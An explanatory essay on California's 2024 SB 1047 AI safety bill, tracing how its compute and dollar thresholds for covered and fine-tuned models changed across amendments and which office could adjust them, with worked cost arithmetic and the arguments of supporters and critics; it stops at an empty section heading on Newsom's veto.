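# Who could change the compute and cost thresholds in California's SB 1047

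## February to early June 2024: the two limits and why the bill had them

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies that train the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February, with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as co-sponsors. Both houses passed it at the end of August. The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required a developer to guard a model against theft, be able to shut it down, and have a written safety protocol before training began. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500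 million of damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the Attorney General could have sued. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, partly because it sorted models by size and ignored how people used them.

These duties fell only on the developer of a "covered model", one large enough to exceed the limits in the bill's definitions. Much of the dispute over SB 1047 was therefore about those limits and who could change them. Critics said a regulator could lower them far enough to cover startups. Defenders answered that only a new law could change the dollar figure. Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, so a claim that fits one version can be wrong about the next.

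### Why count operations, and why 10^26

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model: computers process an enormous amount of data and adjust the weights a little at a time. Each adjustment requires many arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

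The bill used two measures that are easy to confuse, total operations and operations per second. Its limit for models, the compute threshold, was a total of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). It defined a "computing cluster" by speed, at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would reach the compute threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

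Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data. It usually takes far less computing than the original training, and a different company often does it. That made it hard to say whose model the result was.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 placed reporting requirements on companies developing large models. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, explains that SB 1047 took its threshold of 10^26 from that order. Only a handful of organisations could then afford a training run of that size.

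Wiener also told the committee that the average performance of AI models rises predictably with training compute, though performance on any single task is harder to forecast. The largest existing models had probably used only about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Tests suggested that those models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but did show warning signs. He concluded that it was prudent to test models above 10^26 operations before release, because nobody could rule out such capabilities in the next generation without testing. This argument doesn't depend on 10^26 being the point where danger starts. A count of operations also suits a law whose duties begin before training, because a developer can plan the count before there is a model to test.

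### The first definition and its open half

As Wiener introduced it in February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained using more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability.

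By the California Legislature's text of 8 April, the definition of a covered model had become two tests, and a model was covered if it met either. The first was whether it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the year. Earlier editing had left the words "in 2024" in this test by mistake, and Wiener had agreed to remove them. The second was whether it was trained with enough computing power that it could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

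The 2024 date in the clause mattered because training methods improve, so a given level of performance takes less computing over time. If by 2027 a developer could use only 10^25 operations to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26, the bill would have covered the new model at a tenth of the compute threshold. Wiener's side wanted this result so that models powerful enough to cause critical harm would stay covered as training became more efficient.

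For a smaller company, the same clause meant a limit that fell every year by an amount nobody could state in advance. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice, that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year, and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. The committee's staff did not side with the coalition in general, but they agreed that the definition lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used". The February draft had partly answered this by leaving the matter to industry best practice and standard-setting organisations, but the spring rewrite dropped those words without replacing them. Wiener promised to work on the problem.

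The drafts reduced the problem by letting a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the duties for a covered model without hazardous capabilities. A developer could establish this by showing that the model was no more capable than one that had already qualified for the exemption, or than one that was not covered by the bill and was plainly harmless. A startup that caught up with earlier leading models might therefore have been covered but had few duties. It would still have had to certify the basis for its claim under penalty of perjury, and it could not have used this comparison if no such model existed.

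### From "or" to "and"

Wiener answered the startups by announcing a second limit, in dollars, at a public event. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* quotes him as saying there, "I want this to be light touch." Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, said the bill was meant to target an extraordinarily small number of companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

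The California Legislature's amendment of 5 June replaced both of the old alternatives with two tests that a model had to meet together. Its training had to use more than 10^26 operations, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million. The amendment also removed the performance clause, so a model trained with 9×10^25 operations was now outside the bill however capable it was. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that month Wiener's statement that the change left startups "free to innovate without any new burdens".

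The dollar limit, or cost floor, would change once a year from 1 January 2026 in line with the California Consumer Price Index, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. Nobody had any discretion over this adjustment. With inflation of 3 percent, $100 million would become $103 million.

### What counted toward the $100 million

Two weeks after the amendment, Anjney Midha, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), attacked it in an interview that his firm published, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024). He said that nobody had clear definitions of what belonged in the cost of training, such as whether it included researchers' salaries, data purchases, human feedback, training runs before the last one, or the cost of the base model when a company fine-tuned someone else's. He argued that large firms had lawyers to settle such questions in their own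 favour and small firms did not.

The bill's text at the time resolved most of these questions. The relevant cost was that of "that quantity of computing power", which refers back to the operations used to train the model. This excludes salaries, the price of datasets and wages for people who rate a model's answers, though it arguably includes the computing that turns their ratings into new weights. The same amendment changed how courts would calculate penalties. Earlier drafts had capped a first penalty at 10 percent of the cost "to develop the covered model", excluding labour, which might well have included data. In the June text, Wiener's drafters replaced that broader measure with the cost of computing alone, at average cloud prices.

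A developer also had to value its computing at average cloud rates, "as reasonably assessed by the developer at the time of training", rather than at what it had actually paid. A firm with its own data centres therefore could not use its low internal costs to stay under the threshold, and a startup that had overpaid for rented chips would not be pushed over it.

Midha had a better case on earlier runs and base models. An abandoned run that left nothing in the final model is hard to describe as computing used to train it, but the text had no rule for experiments that contributed partly to the final run. The base-model question was more serious. Under another June change, a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original computing counted as a separate model rather than a "derivative" of the original. If a second company added 6×10^25 operations, or 30 percent, to a base model trained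 with 2×10^26, the June definition did not settle whether the new model's computing was 6×10^25, which is below the threshold, or 2.6×10^26, which is far above it. The second company's duties would have depended on the answer. Later drafts gave fine-tuning its own limit.

Initially, the bill also left open when to measure cloud prices. Those prices can change during a training run that lasts months, and a developer's duties began before the run did. The final version used prices at the start of training.

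### Did cheaper computing widen the bill or narrow it?

Midha's other objection was that as algorithms improved and computing became cheaper, models that used far less than 10^26 operations would match those that used 10^26 in 2024, and the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". He compared the operations counted in training to the amount of steel in a car, which helps to distinguish a truck from a sedan but gives little information about what either can do. When his interviewer raised the $100 million amendment, Midha replied that it had the same fundamental flaws.

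This accurately describes how the performance clause in the April text would have affected a startup. But that clause had been out of the bill for two weeks when Midha's interview appeared on 19 June. Under the new wording, both trends he named made a model of a given capability less likely to be covered. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, which puts its model further below the compute threshold, and cheaper computing puts it further below the cost floor.

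The two limits coincide when computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations, because 10^26 operations then cost $100 million. At higher prices, any run that meets the compute threshold also meets the cost floor, so the compute threshold determines whether a model is covered. At lower prices, a run needs more than 10^26 operations to reach the cost floor. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, for example, $100 million buys 2×10^26 operations, and any smaller run is exempt.

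The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported strong rules for the largest models, objected to the amendment for exactly this reason. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, written under the name thezvi, he called the change "The Big Flip" and declared the 10^26 requirement effectively dead. He argued that the law would now grow weaker over time instead of stricter, perhaps within the year. He cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who had put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older Nvidia chip. At the $70 million estimate, a run needed about 1.4×10^26 operations to reach the $100 million cost floor and be covered. Clark's two figures fall on either side of that floor, so in mid-2024 whether a developer right at the compute threshold was covered could have depended on which chips it took as the market average.

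Mowshowitz was right about the direction of the effect, and Midha was wrong. Mowshowitz did not expect the effect to matter much in practice, since the leading companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a run, and a developer behind them could have used the exemption anyway. Budgets do grow, so part of Midha's worry remains. If many more companies came to spend over $100 million on a single run, the bill would cover them too, but they would hardly be the small teams he was speaking for.

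Midha's interviewer also claimed that the bill would have regulated Apple's Macintosh G4, a desktop computer of the 1990s, and Midha called it a great example. The claim is wrong because the 10^26 limit applied to total operations, not speed. A G4 performed a few billion operations per second and would have needed about a billion years to reach 10^26.

### No office could yet move either limit

The legislature made all of these changes. The early drafts created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, as a new office inside the state's Department of Technology. Its main duties in the February text were to review developers' certifications, issue safety guidance, advise the Attorney General on violations, publish anonymised incident reports and charge fees. It could give the legislature technical advice on AI bills when asked, but it had no authority to change the definition of a covered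 model in either the February text or the 8 April text.

The draft of 16 April required the Division to issue guidance by 1 July 2026 on "technical thresholds and benchmarks" for determining whether a model was covered. The Division was to consider how much computing had gone into models with and without hazardous capabilities, as well as similar thresholds in federal law, and to review its guidance at least every 24 months. The guidance could not have changed the 10^26 threshold, which was written into the statute. It might have mattered a good deal for the performance clause, because nobody knew which benchmarks that clause meant, and a developer or judge looking for an answer would probably have started with the Division's list.

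The June amendment removed that possibility too. Without the performance clause, there were no benchmarks left to choose for the definition, and the California Legislature replaced "technical thresholds and benchmarks" in this instruction with "information". The Division's one new task related to the limits was to publish the inflation-adjusted dollar figure each year. As of 5 June 2024, changing the compute threshold or the cost floor beyond that yearly adjustment would have taken a new law. But the next round of amendments, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed, would let the Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

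## June to early August 2024: a new office gains power over the compute threshold

The Assembly's privacy committee proposed this new power for the Frontier Model Division at a hearing on 18 June 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the amended bill to 20 June and the next version to 3 July. The July version remained current until 19 August, and its wording on this power is nearly the same as the committee's proposal.

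### The update power in the July text

Under the California Legislature's text of 3 July, a model would be covered if it exceeded both of the June limits for initial training, or if someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations. From 1 January 2027, the Division would set the compute threshold and this new fine-tuning threshold. It would have to issue its first regulation by that date and a new one every year afterwards. If it missed the deadline, the old numbers would stay in effect until it acted.

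The Division could not touch the $100 million, which would still change only with inflation.

Each regulation had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. It also had to apply to the models that "pose the greatest risk of causing or enabling critical harms". In choosing the numbers, the Division had to take three things into account:

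- how much computing had gone into covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable a critical harm
- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations
- input from academics, industry, government and the open-source community

The first factor did not mention models without hazardous capabilities, which the spring instruction on guidance had included, so it left out the evidence that would best support raising the threshold. The standards also differed. The federal executive order used 10^26 and the European Union's AI Act used 10^25, so a Division that wanted a lower threshold could have cited the AI Act.

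A new Board of Frontier Models would supervise the Division. The Governor would appoint three of its five members, one each from the open-source community, industry and academia, subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint the other two. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* objected that a party controlling the legislature would therefore control the board, and through it the Division.

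### What the committee wanted the power for

The committee's staff thought the compute threshold might need to rise or fall. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) judged that the largest existing models, trained with around 10^25 operations, were unlikely to cause a critical harm. Better data and designs might one day make a model of that size dangerous, and the threshold should then fall. But models trained with 10^26 operations might also turn out to be harmless. In five years, with models a thousand times larger in use, testing models of that size might make no sense and would overload the Division with paperwork.

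The staff called the Division's discretion "considerably constrained" because each regulation had to meet certain standards and only the legislature could change the $100 million cost floor. They wrote that the legislature might have to change it if 10^26 operations came to cost less than the floor and models of that size proved dangerous.

The same amendments abolished the limited duty exemption, so if the threshold had been lowered, developers of the newly covered models would have faced the full set of duties.

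### Wiener's letter and the reply

On 1 July Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz and to Y Combinator, an investor in very young startups, to correct what he considered false statements about the bill. Y Combinator had complained that 10^26 was a poor measure because the technology was still changing. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, said he could understand the concern and offered the power to update the threshold as part of the answer. He wrote that a more flexible threshold would let the law adapt as people learned more about risk. He told both firms several times that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million.

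Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that the bill "imposes no requirements or guardrails on this process" and gave the Division "far too much unchecked discretion". The firm saw a significant risk that startups would increasingly fall under the Division's authority.

The statement about guardrails is wrong, because the July text contained both a target for the regulations and a list of factors to weigh. A better objection would have been that these guardrails were weak, since the Division had only to "take into account" the listed factors. The bill did not define "greatest risk" or set a minimum threshold, and it required courts to construe the whole act liberally in favour of its purposes. A threshold of 5×10^25 would have been much easier to defend as a way to identify the riskiest models than one of 10^23, which would have been hard to defend, given the European figure.

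The definition of a covered model let the Division change only the two operation counts. The bill's instruction to "update the definition" sounds broad, and the firm also wrote that the Division could "otherwise amend" it, but a regulator cannot delete a dollar figure that the legislature has written into a statute.

Lawyers advising companies interpreted the power much as the committee did. Orrick (2024) told clients in July that the Division could raise or lower the thresholds and that its annual updates might widen the law's reach. Foley & Lardner (2024) called the $100 million cost threshold the key figure to watch because the statute fixed it, while the Division could adjust the compute threshold.

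Mowshowitz reports in *Guide to SB 1047* that the economist Tyler Cowen and the policy writer Dean Ball were among those who warned, more broadly, that a new regulator would look for things to regulate. For initial training, the cost floor limited how far a Division inclined to do so could have gone.

### How far a lower threshold could reach

To be covered, a newly trained model had to exceed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. The Division would control only the compute threshold. Lowering it could therefore add models only while it was above the number of operations that $100 million would buy at those prices.

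Which of the two was larger depended on the price and speed of chips. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) based his figure of about $70 million for 10^26 operations on a price of $2 per chip-hour for the H100, then Nvidia's latest chip. That price assumes a bulk discount. He also assumed that developers would use FP8, a fast, low-precision number format, and get 40 percent of the chip's peak speed, so that each chip performs 2.88×10^18 operations an hour.

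Many developers used BF16, a more precise format that runs at half the speed. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model released that July, in BF16 at about 400 trillion operations per second per chip, or roughly 1.4×10^18 an hour. The bill also used average market prices, which were probably above Clark's discounted rate. The table starts with an illustrative price of $2.50 and then halves it.

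| Price and speed of one H100 | Cost of 10^26 operations | What $100 million buys | Effect of lowering T below 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.50 an hour, 1.4×10^18 operations an hour | $176 million | 5.7×10^25 operations | Can add models between 5.7×10^25 and 10^26 |
| $1.25 an hour, same speed | $88 million | 1.1×10^26 operations | Adds none |
| Clark: $2 an hour, 2.88×10^18 operations an hour | $69 million | 1.4×10^26 operations | Adds none |

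At $2.50, then, the Division could have used its update power to make the bill cover more models, but only ones that cost over $100 million to train. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8×10^25 operations, or about $67 million on the same assumptions, so the bill would not have covered it even if the Division had set T at zero.

Mowshowitz's guide to the August version says that changing the compute threshold could remove models from coverage but could not add any. That is correct for models that cost less than $100 million, but not for the models in the first row, which cost more than that and were exempt only because T was 10^26.

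That gap would probably have closed before the power took effect. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assumed in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the computing a dollar buys grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude, or about 38 percent, a year. If cloud prices had followed that trend from mid-2024, $100 million would have bought about 1.3×10^26 operations by January 2027. The Division could then have lowered T by any amount in its first regulation without adding any newly trained models. Raising T would still have had an effect if the new number was above F.

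The July text left one gap for companies in the first row's position because it had no transition rule for models already trained. If a developer finished an exempt $140 million model in 2026, the model could have become covered in 2027, too late for the developer to do what the bill required before training.

### Money raised and money spent on one model

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the cost floor gave startups little protection. The firm wrote that training costs "routinely exceed" $100 million even for early-stage AI startups. As evidence, it said many had received well over that amount from investors to pay for training.

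But the bill counted the cost of computing for one model, while the money a company raises also pays for staff, experiments and the next model. Cottier and colleagues broke down the development costs of four large models, including GPT-4. Excluding stock given to employees, staff accounted for 19 to 33 percent of the total, and nearly all the rest went on computing. Experiments and failed attempts brought total computing to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. A startup that spent $100 million on a single model in those proportions would have spent roughly $17 million to $68 million on the final run.

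The researchers' estimates for the largest companies also make "routinely" hard to believe. They estimated that the most expensive publicly announced runs cost $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, counting energy and the value the hardware lost during training. Estimates based on cloud prices, which the bill used, were about twice as high on average, so a few of the biggest runs may have passed $100 million. Clark also thought that very few American companies had spent that much on one run.

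Andreessen Horowitz had a better point about growth. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training leading models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The bill would have covered a startup trying to compete at that level, but the startup would also have needed hundreds of millions of dollars.

The firm misread the bill when it tried to show that coverage was already spreading. It counted at least three existing models above 3×10^25 operations and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within the year, but 3×10^25 was the limit for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Orrick and Foley & Lardner both reported that no known model had reached the limit for initial training.

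### Fine-tuning had no cost floor

Andreessen Horowitz was right, however, that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The $100 million threshold appeared only in the half of the definition of a covered model that dealt with initial training. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model past the fine-tuning threshold became the developer of a new covered model.

Until 2027 this made little practical difference. At $2.50 an hour and the BF16 speed, 3×10^25 operations cost about $53 million. From 2027 the Division could have set the compute threshold at any level, subject only to the soft standards described above.

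The committee's own analysis contained an argument for setting it much lower. Its staff doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much further training. They cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is about one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 figure, so if a model took 10^26 operations to train on 13 trillion tokens, fine-tuning it on 200,000 would take about 1.5×10^18. One H100 could do that in roughly an hour, for less than $3.

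The Division would have had good reasons not to set the threshold anywhere near that low. Almost all fine-tuning at that scale is harmless, so the regulation would have fitted badly with the instruction to target the greatest risks. It would also have moved responsibility for the modified models from a large company to thousands of small teams, because a fine-tuner that passed the threshold became the developer. The rule could affect only people who started from a covered model, so it would not have applied to a startup fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B, wherever the threshold was set. But if Meta or another company had released the weights of a covered model, a small firm building on it would have had to trust the Division's judgment, because the statute gave it no dollar figure to rely on.

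Wiener's letter did not address this. He described the update power as authority over the 10^26 figure and left out the fine-tuning threshold. In one passage he acknowledged that a developer could become covered by fine-tuning with "massive amounts of compute", but elsewhere he wrote that only models costing over $100 million were covered. The committee's summary had the same flaw. On 11 August he told Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who had criticised the bill, that the bill also covered derivative models "overhauled at significant expense". Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) was accurate about what 3×10^25 operations would cost at the time, but the version of the bill then in print did not require any expense.

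### Who became a developer

Andreessen Horowitz went further and claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The firm cited the definition of a "covered model derivative", which included copies with changes unrelated to fine-tuning and set no minimum cost or computing power for those changes.

The definition of a derivative was that broad, but the main safety duties fell on developers. The July text defined a developer as a person who initially trained a covered model, or who fine-tuned one with enough computing to pass the threshold. A startup that connected a covered model to its own software, or fine-tuned it lightly, had made a derivative without becoming a developer. The original developer still had to take reasonable steps to stop that derivative from causing critical harm. That duty could have hurt the startup indirectly, because a developer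 worried about what others might do with its model could have restricted access or kept the weights private.

It was unclear how the fine-tuning threshold applied when several people fine-tuned the same model in turn. Wiener's office later clarified in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a person who fine-tuned a model had duties only if they did the full threshold amount themselves.

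### Anthropic's proposal to allow only increases

Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, objected to the Division on similar grounds but proposed specific changes. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said many people reasonably worried about the Division's "very wide latitude", which might harm startups and independent developers. Its complaint was mostly about the Division's role in setting safety standards, but the letter also discussed both thresholds.

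The company wanted to abolish the Division and let the existing Government Operations Agency raise, but not lower, the threshold for covered models after public notice and comment. That would have kept the models in the table's first row from being covered, but the legislature would have had to act if smaller models proved dangerous.

For fine-tuning, Anthropic proposed a minimum of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. An initially trained covered model had to cost more than $100 million, so 10 percent would always have been the larger figure for anyone fine-tuning one. Fine-tuning a $500 million model, for example, would have created a new covered model only if the fine-tuning cost at least $50 million. Legislators adopted a simpler dollar minimum in August.

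## August and September 2024: the final wording and the veto

On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill by 11 votes to 3, with amendments that met many of Anthropic's requests. The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, gave the power to update the thresholds to the existing Government Operations Agency, and set a cost floor for fine-tuning. The bill history on FastDemocracy dates the amended text to 19 August and the last changes to 22 August. The Assembly approved the final version on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9.

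### The agency writes and the Board approves

The version that reached the Governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), gave the agency the Division's deadlines and its power to change the two operation counts, but the agency could not change either dollar figure. A regulation took effect only after the Board of Frontier Models approved it.

The Board grew from five members to nine and was to take shape in January 2026:

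- The Governor, with Senate confirmation, would appoint one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
- The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics with expertise in AI.
- The Senate Rules Committee would appoint two members of its own choosing.

Legislators probably added the academic requirement on 22 August. LexBlog reported that that day's changes appeared to concern only the Board's membership, and Mowshowitz's guide to the earlier August text lists the Speaker's two seats without the requirement.

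Members could not take instructions from anyone, hold a job incompatible with their duties, or have a financial interest in a company "subject to regulation by the board". The last rule would almost certainly have excluded employees of OpenAI or Google, so the industry seat would probably have gone to someone from a smaller company. The founder of a startup just below the thresholds could apparently have served, and would have had a good reason to vote against lowering them.

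The independence rule was in tension with another rule, which let whoever appointed a member dismiss that member at any time. The Governor would have appointed five of the nine members, and also appoints the head of the Government Operations Agency. The bill did not state how many votes an approval needed. If a simple majority was enough, a determined Governor could have controlled both the drafting of a new threshold and its approval.

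Many summaries simplified this by describing the Board as setting the thresholds itself. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* did so, as did Mowshowitz in his list of the Board's tasks, although he correctly named the agency elsewhere in the guide. The Board could reject a number, and could presumably have told the agency what it would accept, but it had no authority to issue one. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, made the opposite mistake and told listeners that the Board was gone, because he had confused it with the Division.

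### From "greatest" to "significant" risk

Under the July text, the regulator had to target the models that posed the "greatest risk" of critical harm. The final text changed "greatest risk" to "significant risk", which would have affected the thresholds the agency could defend.

"Greatest" is a relative standard. Suppose that by 2029 the largest models are trained with 10^28 operations, and that models trained with 10^26 can still help someone make a biological weapon. Under the July wording, the developer of a 10^26 model could have argued that the threshold had to rise, because the greatest risk now came from models trained with a hundred times more compute. Under the final wording, the agency could have left the threshold where it was, because a model's risk can be significant even when another model poses a bigger one.

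The change also gave the agency a better reason to raise the threshold. Some model always poses the greatest risk, even if every model is harmless. If tests had shown that no model trained with 10^27 operations could do serious damage, the agency could have exempted all such models because none posed a significant risk.

The bill did not define "significant", and the factors the agency had to weigh were otherwise much the same as in July. The new wording probably made a low threshold easier to justify in court. That would have worried startups much more if the same amendments had not also set a dollar threshold for fine-tuning.

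### The $10 million floor for fine-tuning

Under the July text, a regulator could in principle have lowered the fine-tuning threshold until a job costing a few dollars created a new covered model. After the August amendments, a company would become the developer of a new covered model only if its fine-tuning passed the threshold and also used computing worth more than $10 million at average cloud prices when the fine-tuning began. The $10 million would rise with inflation from 2026, like the $100 million for initial training.

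The new floor would hardly have mattered until 2027, because 3×10^25 operations cost about $53 million at $2.50 an hour and BF16 speed, already far above $10 million. From 2027 the floor would have limited how far the agency could usefully lower the threshold. At the same price and speed, $10 million buys about 5.7×10^24 operations, so lowering the threshold more than about fivefold would not have covered anyone else.

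Falling prices would have shrunk this room. The table applies Cottier and colleagues' trend of 38 percent more computing per dollar each year to the two sets of mid-2024 assumptions used for initial training.

| Assumptions | Cost of 3×10^25 operations | What $10 million buys | How far a lower threshold could still add models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.50 an hour, BF16 speed, mid-2024 | $53 million | 5.7×10^24 operations | About fivefold |
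| Same, on trend to January 2027 | $24 million | 1.3×10^25 operations | A little over twofold |
| Clark's price and speed, mid-2024 | $21 million | 1.4×10^25 operations | About twofold |
| Same, on trend to January 2027 | $9 million | 3.2×10^25 operations | Not at all |

When the update power took effect, the agency could have added companies that spent between $10 million and $24 million on fine-tuning a single covered model, or possibly no companies at all. Labenz thought even $10 million was too high, because most fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of that and nearly all the responsibility for modified models would stay with the original developer. He thought this might be unfair to Meta, which releases its models for others to modify.

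The drafters also put the $10 million threshold into the definition of a derivative, apparently by mistake. Under a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million and stayed within the operations limit. A copy fine-tuned for $50,000 would have been neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, so the original developer's duties for derivatives would not have covered it. The bill's supporters didn't read it that way. Mowshowitz wrote that cheaper fine-tunes remained the original developer's responsibility, and a court told to interpret the bill liberally would probably have agreed.

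### Could the agency only remove models?

The bill's sponsors wrote in the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* that the agency could update the operation counts but not the dollar amounts, and that anyone who fine-tuned a model using less than $10 million of computing had "no obligations under the bill". Both statements match the bill's text.

Mowshowitz wrote that, given the dollar limits, lowering the compute thresholds "would not do anything" and only raising them mattered. He also wrote that the agency "cannot lower them", which is legally wrong, because the agency could have set by regulation any number that the Board would approve and a court would uphold. His argument relied on a price forecast. He was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027, and he presumed that 3×10^25 would cost less than $10 million.

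The earlier arithmetic supports the forecast for initial training, but the forecast for fine-tuning was shakier. It barely comes true on Clark's figures. At $2.50 an hour and BF16 speed instead, prices would have had to fall more than fivefold in two and a half years, a drop that would take until about 2029 on the assumed trend. A chip shortage that raised cloud prices would have delayed it further.

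Mowshowitz also made a weaker claim, that no official could "expand the definition in any meaningful way", and this one is correct. The agency could not have extended it to a company that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning or $100 million on initial training. In an informal survey he reported, only about a quarter of people were confident that the $100 million limit could not be lowered, although the agency had no power to lower it.

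He attributed the bill's odd structure to the distrust it had met. Wiener had started with a flexible definition, and everyone hated it. When the drafters proposed letting a regulator adjust the number, some people predicted that the regulator would never raise it, and others predicted that the regulator would lower it. Fixed dollar amounts were the only answer to people who expected any flexibility to be abused.

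The bill put no upper limit on either threshold. The agency could have exempted every existing model by raising the compute threshold far enough, if it could persuade the Board that none of them posed a significant risk. Raising the fine-tuning threshold would have left the original developer responsible for models that other companies had altered heavily and at great expense. Mowshowitz thought this would matter little in practice, since a court would see that the original developer had not materially enabled the harm.

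### Regulators who look for work

Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center and one of the bill's first public critics, had a broader worry that did not depend on the arithmetic. He explained it in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a Hyperdimensional essay about the earlier draft, which included a Frontier Model Division and had no dollar minimum for fine-tuning.

Ball asked readers to imagine working at the Division in a world where the feared catastrophes never come. The Division has little to do except file paperwork, but its staff want to prove their worth. "Your job is to police something," he wrote. Then parents begin to teach their children with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions turn to their allies in the legislature. The Division has no authority over education, but it regulates the models the parents use. It reviews the developer's safety documents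 again and finds them inadequate, and perhaps a lawsuit follows. In the next session, grateful legislators give the Division more staff and wider powers.

Ball also thought the Division could lower the fine-tuning threshold until it covered nearly every model used in schools or law firms, perhaps with a different number for each industry. The $10 million floor ruled out most of this, and the final text had only one fine-tuning threshold. Abolishing the Division addressed another of his objections. In the comments on Hyperdimensional, someone who is evidently Ball objected to creating "people who do nothing but work on regulating advanced AI models all day" and preferred narrow interventions by the Attorney General, who would have enforced the final bill.

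In the debate on The Cognitive Revolution that August, Ball said he was significantly less concerned than before about what the agency would do. But he still expected the regime to "be expanded over time", and he thought the Government Operations Agency a poor choice to run it, because it mostly handles personnel and IT for the rest of the state government. He was now more concerned about the agency's other powers. It would write binding rules for auditors, and Ball imagined one that required an audit to examine how customers used a model. A developer that had released its weights could not supply that information, so it could never pass. The agency would also issue safety guidance, and he warned that guidance often works like law even when it isn't binding.

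Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, speaking for the sponsors, replied that the guidance was voluntary and that the audit rules covered how to conduct a fair audit, not how developers should build their systems. He agreed that a flat compute threshold would have affected more and more people as computing became cheaper, and he credited online critics with helping to get that fixed. His main argument was against waiting. If California passed nothing and AI then frightened the public, he expected governments to react as they had with the Patriot Act, with a few national security officials making hurried decisions. Ball conceded that this was the major risk of waiting, but he was willing to take it because he did not yet see enough evidence that the bill's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

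No wording could have prevented the last step in Ball's story, where legislators widen the law. A dollar limit in a statute binds an agency but not the next legislature, which could have changed $100 million to $10 million with an ordinary bill. The staff of the Assembly's privacy committee had already described a case in which legislators might need to lower the figure. A legislature can also pass a strict law where none existed before, so Ball's argument works only if SB 1047 would have made the later step easier. It probably would have, somewhat, because changing one number in a working law takes less effort than writing a new one, and the agency and the Board would have been there to recommend the change. Companies would at least have had warning, because legislators would have had to vote on the change in public.

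Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, thought the bill would come to cover more companies even if nobody changed it. In *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, a podcast episode recorded about a week before the Assembly vote, Sriram Krishnan asked him why startups should care about a law for the largest models. Casado answered that "$100 million is not a lot" in AI, even for a startup, and that he worked with several private companies that would do training runs of that size. He cited the 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order as a warning about fixed numbers, saying the industry had caught up with that figure "within a year and a half". But the order was only ten months old, and lawyers had reported in July that no known model had reached the bill's limit for initial training. His point about spending was stronger, because spending was growing much faster than the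 inflation adjustment.

### Newsom's objection

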